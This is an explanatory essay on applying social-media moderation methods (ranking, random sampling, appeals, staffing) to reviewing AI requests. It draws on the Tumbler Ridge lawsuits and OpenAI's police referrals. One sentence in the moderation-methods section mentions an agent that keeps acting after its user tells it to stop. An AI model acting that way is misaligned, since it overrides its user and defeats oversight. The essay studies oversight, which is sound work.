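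British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That may be true, but it is hard to prove. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and nobody can be sure what they would have done with the conversations. The province also says OpenAI has refused to show the conversations to provincial officials. Witnesses to the shooting have filed another 30 lawsuits. No court had tested the claims against the company when the new suits were announced, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

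An official inquiry has not produced findings either. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and ordered OpenAI to hand over documents in September. The company is challenging the order in court, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. In November the province's departing attorney general asked the incoming government to confirm that it would continue the lawsuit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). For now, outsiders know about the reviewers' decision mainly from OpenAI and anonymous employees, and can't judge whether it was sensible given the evidence the reviewers had.

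A Florida case went differently. In March 2026 a man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described where he would wait for her and said he had bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), OpenAI reviewed the conversation and reported him to the FBI, and he was arrested and pleaded guilty. He had named a target, a method and a deadline, so even a strict rule would have covered his case.

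OpenAI made over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). As with a platform's count of removals, readers can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many cases reviewers considered and how the referred ones turned out. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

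Other kinds of danger raise the same question about escalation. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI suspended their accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

### Which moderation steps carry over

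Of the platforms' methods, automatic decisions carry over best to AI requests. A platform usually judges what a user has already written, whereas an AI provider can check the request before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it. Microsoft filters both in real time. The provider can also give a partial answer, much as a platform can demote a post instead of removing it. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discuss violence for factual or educational purposes while leaving out operational detail. Hash matching is less useful than on platforms because it recognises uploaded images but not newly worded questions.

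*User flags* are mostly unavailable to AI providers. On Snapchat, 98% of enforcement against harassment followed a user's report rather than automated detection, but in a private exchange with a model, the only witness is the person who asked, and someone planning harm won't report the answer. OpenAI accepts outside reports, but outsiders can report only what leaves the conversation. A victim who receives a fraudulent letter may not know which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it. A provider therefore depends much more on its own software than a social platform does, and it will seldom receive complaints about what that software misses.

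Ranking by views also fails, because a private request has no future views. Meta's 2021 formula calculated a post's value by adding a constant to its predicted views and multiplying the sum by severity. For private requests, that would leave a ranking by severity alone, which doesn't distinguish a threat that a reviewer can still stop from one that is already too late to stop. A better ranking would multiply the chance that a case is real by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm a review could still prevent. The numbers below are invented.

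| Case | Chance that it is real | Harm if real | Share a review can still prevent | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudulent letter, already sent | 90% | 10 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Two weeks of questions that may concern a poisoning | 5% | 10,000 | 50% | 250 |
| An agent about to empty a company's bank account | 20% | 500 | 100% | 100 |

An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by sending payments or changing files. The agent in the table has a lower priority than the possible poisoning, but a reviewer should look at the agent first, because an hour later it may be too late to prevent any harm. For the same reason, Meta decided to rank posts by how quickly their value was changing.

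For agents, even a fast queue may be too slow. A three-minute wait is good for a reported post but useless if a transfer takes a second. The provider would have to hold the action until someone approves it, and can do that only for a short list of actions that are hard to reverse, or people would spend the day approving routine payments. Holding actions also requires reviewers with time to spare, because waiting times rise steeply when reviewers are almost fully busy. OpenAI gives another example of harm that develops during a task: an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. The user's original request may have been harmless, so a reviewer would need the record of what the agent did.

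Harm can also be spread over many exchanges that each look innocent. Platforms face the same problem with harassment, where dozens of trivial messages add up to abuse. AI providers have an advantage because they see both sides of the exchange and can group requests by account, but this helps only if the system keeps enough history. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its existing checks for Zero Data Retention customers covered each exchange only in isolation, a gap that Private Safety Processing is meant to close.

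Reviewing AI requests poses much the same staffing problems as moderating social platforms. Reviewers still have to cover languages such as Latvian at all hours, and disturbing conversations can harm them as disturbing videos do. Some cases also need knowledge that few moderators have, such as enough chemistry to tell a student's question from a dangerous one. A long conversation takes more time to review than a caption, so the platforms' figure of 133 reviews per person per day is probably too high for AI requests.

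Random sampling is the platforms' best method of finding what they missed, but it conflicts with AI providers' privacy rules. Microsoft's reviewers can read an exchange only if software has flagged it or the pattern of use around it, so they can't randomly sample unflagged exchanges to see what the software missed. For some customers whose content its staff can't read, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests for automated safety review. This covers more than flagged requests, but it relies on models to check other models, and they risk making the same mistakes, as automated systems on platforms do.

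*Appeals* are easier in one respect, because a provider that stores conversations has the whole record, whereas an outside dispute body often can't get the post that led to a suspension. Microsoft's practice of contacting customers before cutting them off may also prevent some wrongful suspensions. But appeals are even more one-sided than on platforms, because a user may contest a ban but nobody appeals against a harmful answer that the model gave to someone who wanted it.

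### A design for a billion requests a day

A hypothetical AI service receives 1 billion requests a day from 5 million accounts, and its staff can do 20,000 reviews a day. That is one review per 50,000 requests, a rate about 45 times lower than the earlier estimate for Meta. At the pace of Meta's reviewers, those reviews would take about 150 people every day. If reading a conversation takes five times as long as reading a post, they would take 750 people.

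| Use | Reviews a day | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked flags | 12,000 | The accounts and conversations with the highest priority |
| Random sample | 5,000 | Exchanges drawn without regard to their score |
| Appeals | 3,000 | Complaints about suspensions and other restrictions |

Flagged requests get the most reviews because reviewers find the most harm there. Suppose a service receives one billion requests a day, and one in 100,000 is part of something harmful. Those 10,000 requests all come from 50 accounts that each send 200. A weak warning signal appears in 6% of the harmful requests and 1% of ordinary ones. If the service queued each request with this signal separately, it would have about 10 million flags a day, and only about one in 17,000 would be from a harmful account.

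Grouping requests by account makes review much more effective. If the service flags accounts with at least eight signals in a day, it catches about 46 of the 50 harmful accounts and about 5,000 of the ordinary ones. One flagged account in 110 is then harmful, and the reviewers can look at all of them with time left over. The real gain would be smaller because some ordinary users, such as crime novelists and security researchers, will set off the signal day after day. Grouping also doesn't help when 10,000 accounts each send one harmful request among 199 harmless ones.

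In light of Tumbler Ridge, the service should also reserve some of the 12,000 reviews, perhaps 500, for rechecking cases that a reviewer closed without escalating. Whenever it changes its referral criteria, it should reassess the old cases under the new criteria.

The random sample is there to find what the software never flagged. How much it can detect depends on how common the harm is.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests a day | How often 5,000 random reviews find one |
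|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Five times a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | Every 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | Every 20 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | Every five and a half years |

The sample would reveal a widespread failure within a day, such as a broken classifier that lets through one harmful request in every 1,000. If the rate were one in 100,000, a whole month of reviews would have a 22% chance of finding nothing. Over a 90-day quarter, reviewers would expect to find four or five cases. If they found four, the true number of harmful requests could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 23,000 a day, so the service couldn't tell whether harm had doubled since the previous quarter.

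Labelling mistakes make this problem worse, as they do for prevalence estimates. If reviewers wrongly flag one in every 1,000 harmless exchanges, false alarms will outnumber real cases by about 100 to one. Experts should therefore recheck the five or so exchanges flagged each day.

An LLM can help reviewers find many more harmful exchanges for the same amount of reading. Suppose it reads 5 million random exchanges a day, flags 90% of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers then check about 5,000 flagged exchanges a day and find 45 harmful ones, whereas a plain random sample of 5,000 would find one every 20 days. Nearly all the exchanges they read are still innocent, but the LLM has flagged each of them as suspicious. The plain sample would expose 1.8 million exchanges a year to staff without any suspicion. Checking only flagged exchanges can't reveal the harm that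 the LLM misses, so the service should keep part of the 5,000 for exchanges that the LLM passed, although this part will detect only common mistakes.

Neither sample covers customers whose requests are exempt from storage. If those customers send 30% of the requests, the service can estimate harm only for the other 70%, and it has no basis for assuming that the exempt customers are the same. It should at least publish the share of requests that the samples exclude.

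Three thousand reviews a day should be plenty for appeals at first. By the earlier estimate, users appealed less than 7% of decisions on large platforms in the EU. At 7%, the service could restrict nearly 43,000 accounts a day and still have a person read every appeal. People who lose a paid account that their business depends on will probably appeal more often. If appeals fall below 3,000 a day, reviewers should use the spare time to recheck a random sample of suspensions, since many users with a good case never complain.

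### The case for and against the precedent

The first argument for applying the platforms' experience to AI providers is that both have few people to review enormous volumes in which violations are rare. Both will therefore produce many false alarms, and neither can learn what it missed from the cases it caught. Their organisational failures also look alike. Activists in Myanmar found that Facebook had no proper channel for emergencies, and OpenAI had to ask a provincial government how to reach the police. An AI provider that ignored this record would probably repeat mistakes that platforms made years ago, including publishing counts with no denominator.

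Human review can also fail. At Facebook in Myanmar and at OpenAI in 2025, people examined a case and left the danger in place. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't have helped if they had applied the same criteria.

The first argument against applying these methods to AI requests is that most of the platforms' published experience concerns posts that other people can see. Meta leaves private conversations out of its prevalence estimates, and requests to a chatbot are more like those conversations than like public posts. The methods with the best evidence, such as sampling views and ranking by reach, come from moderating public posts, which is the part of moderation that least resembles reviewing AI requests.

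Responsibility also differs, because an AI provider's own model writes the answers, whereas a platform carries what its users write. That is why British Columbia accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product as well as failing to warn the police. It is also why the provider, unlike a platform, can retrain the model to stop giving a harmful answer to any user, instead of finding each user who received it.

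The most serious objection is that these methods are poorly suited to rare disasters. A platform can do well by reducing the average number of harmful views, since most single posts do limited damage and a late removal still prevents some of it. An average is a poor guide when one answer could help somebody kill many people. If 100 of a billion daily requests were dangerous, the random sample in the worked design would include one every five and a half years on average. For fraud, spam and harassment, which are common enough to measure, the platforms' methods should work reasonably well once the ranking no longer relies on views. For the rarest and worst requests, a provider has to rely mainly on limiting what the model will answer and who can use it, because later human review will usually come too late.
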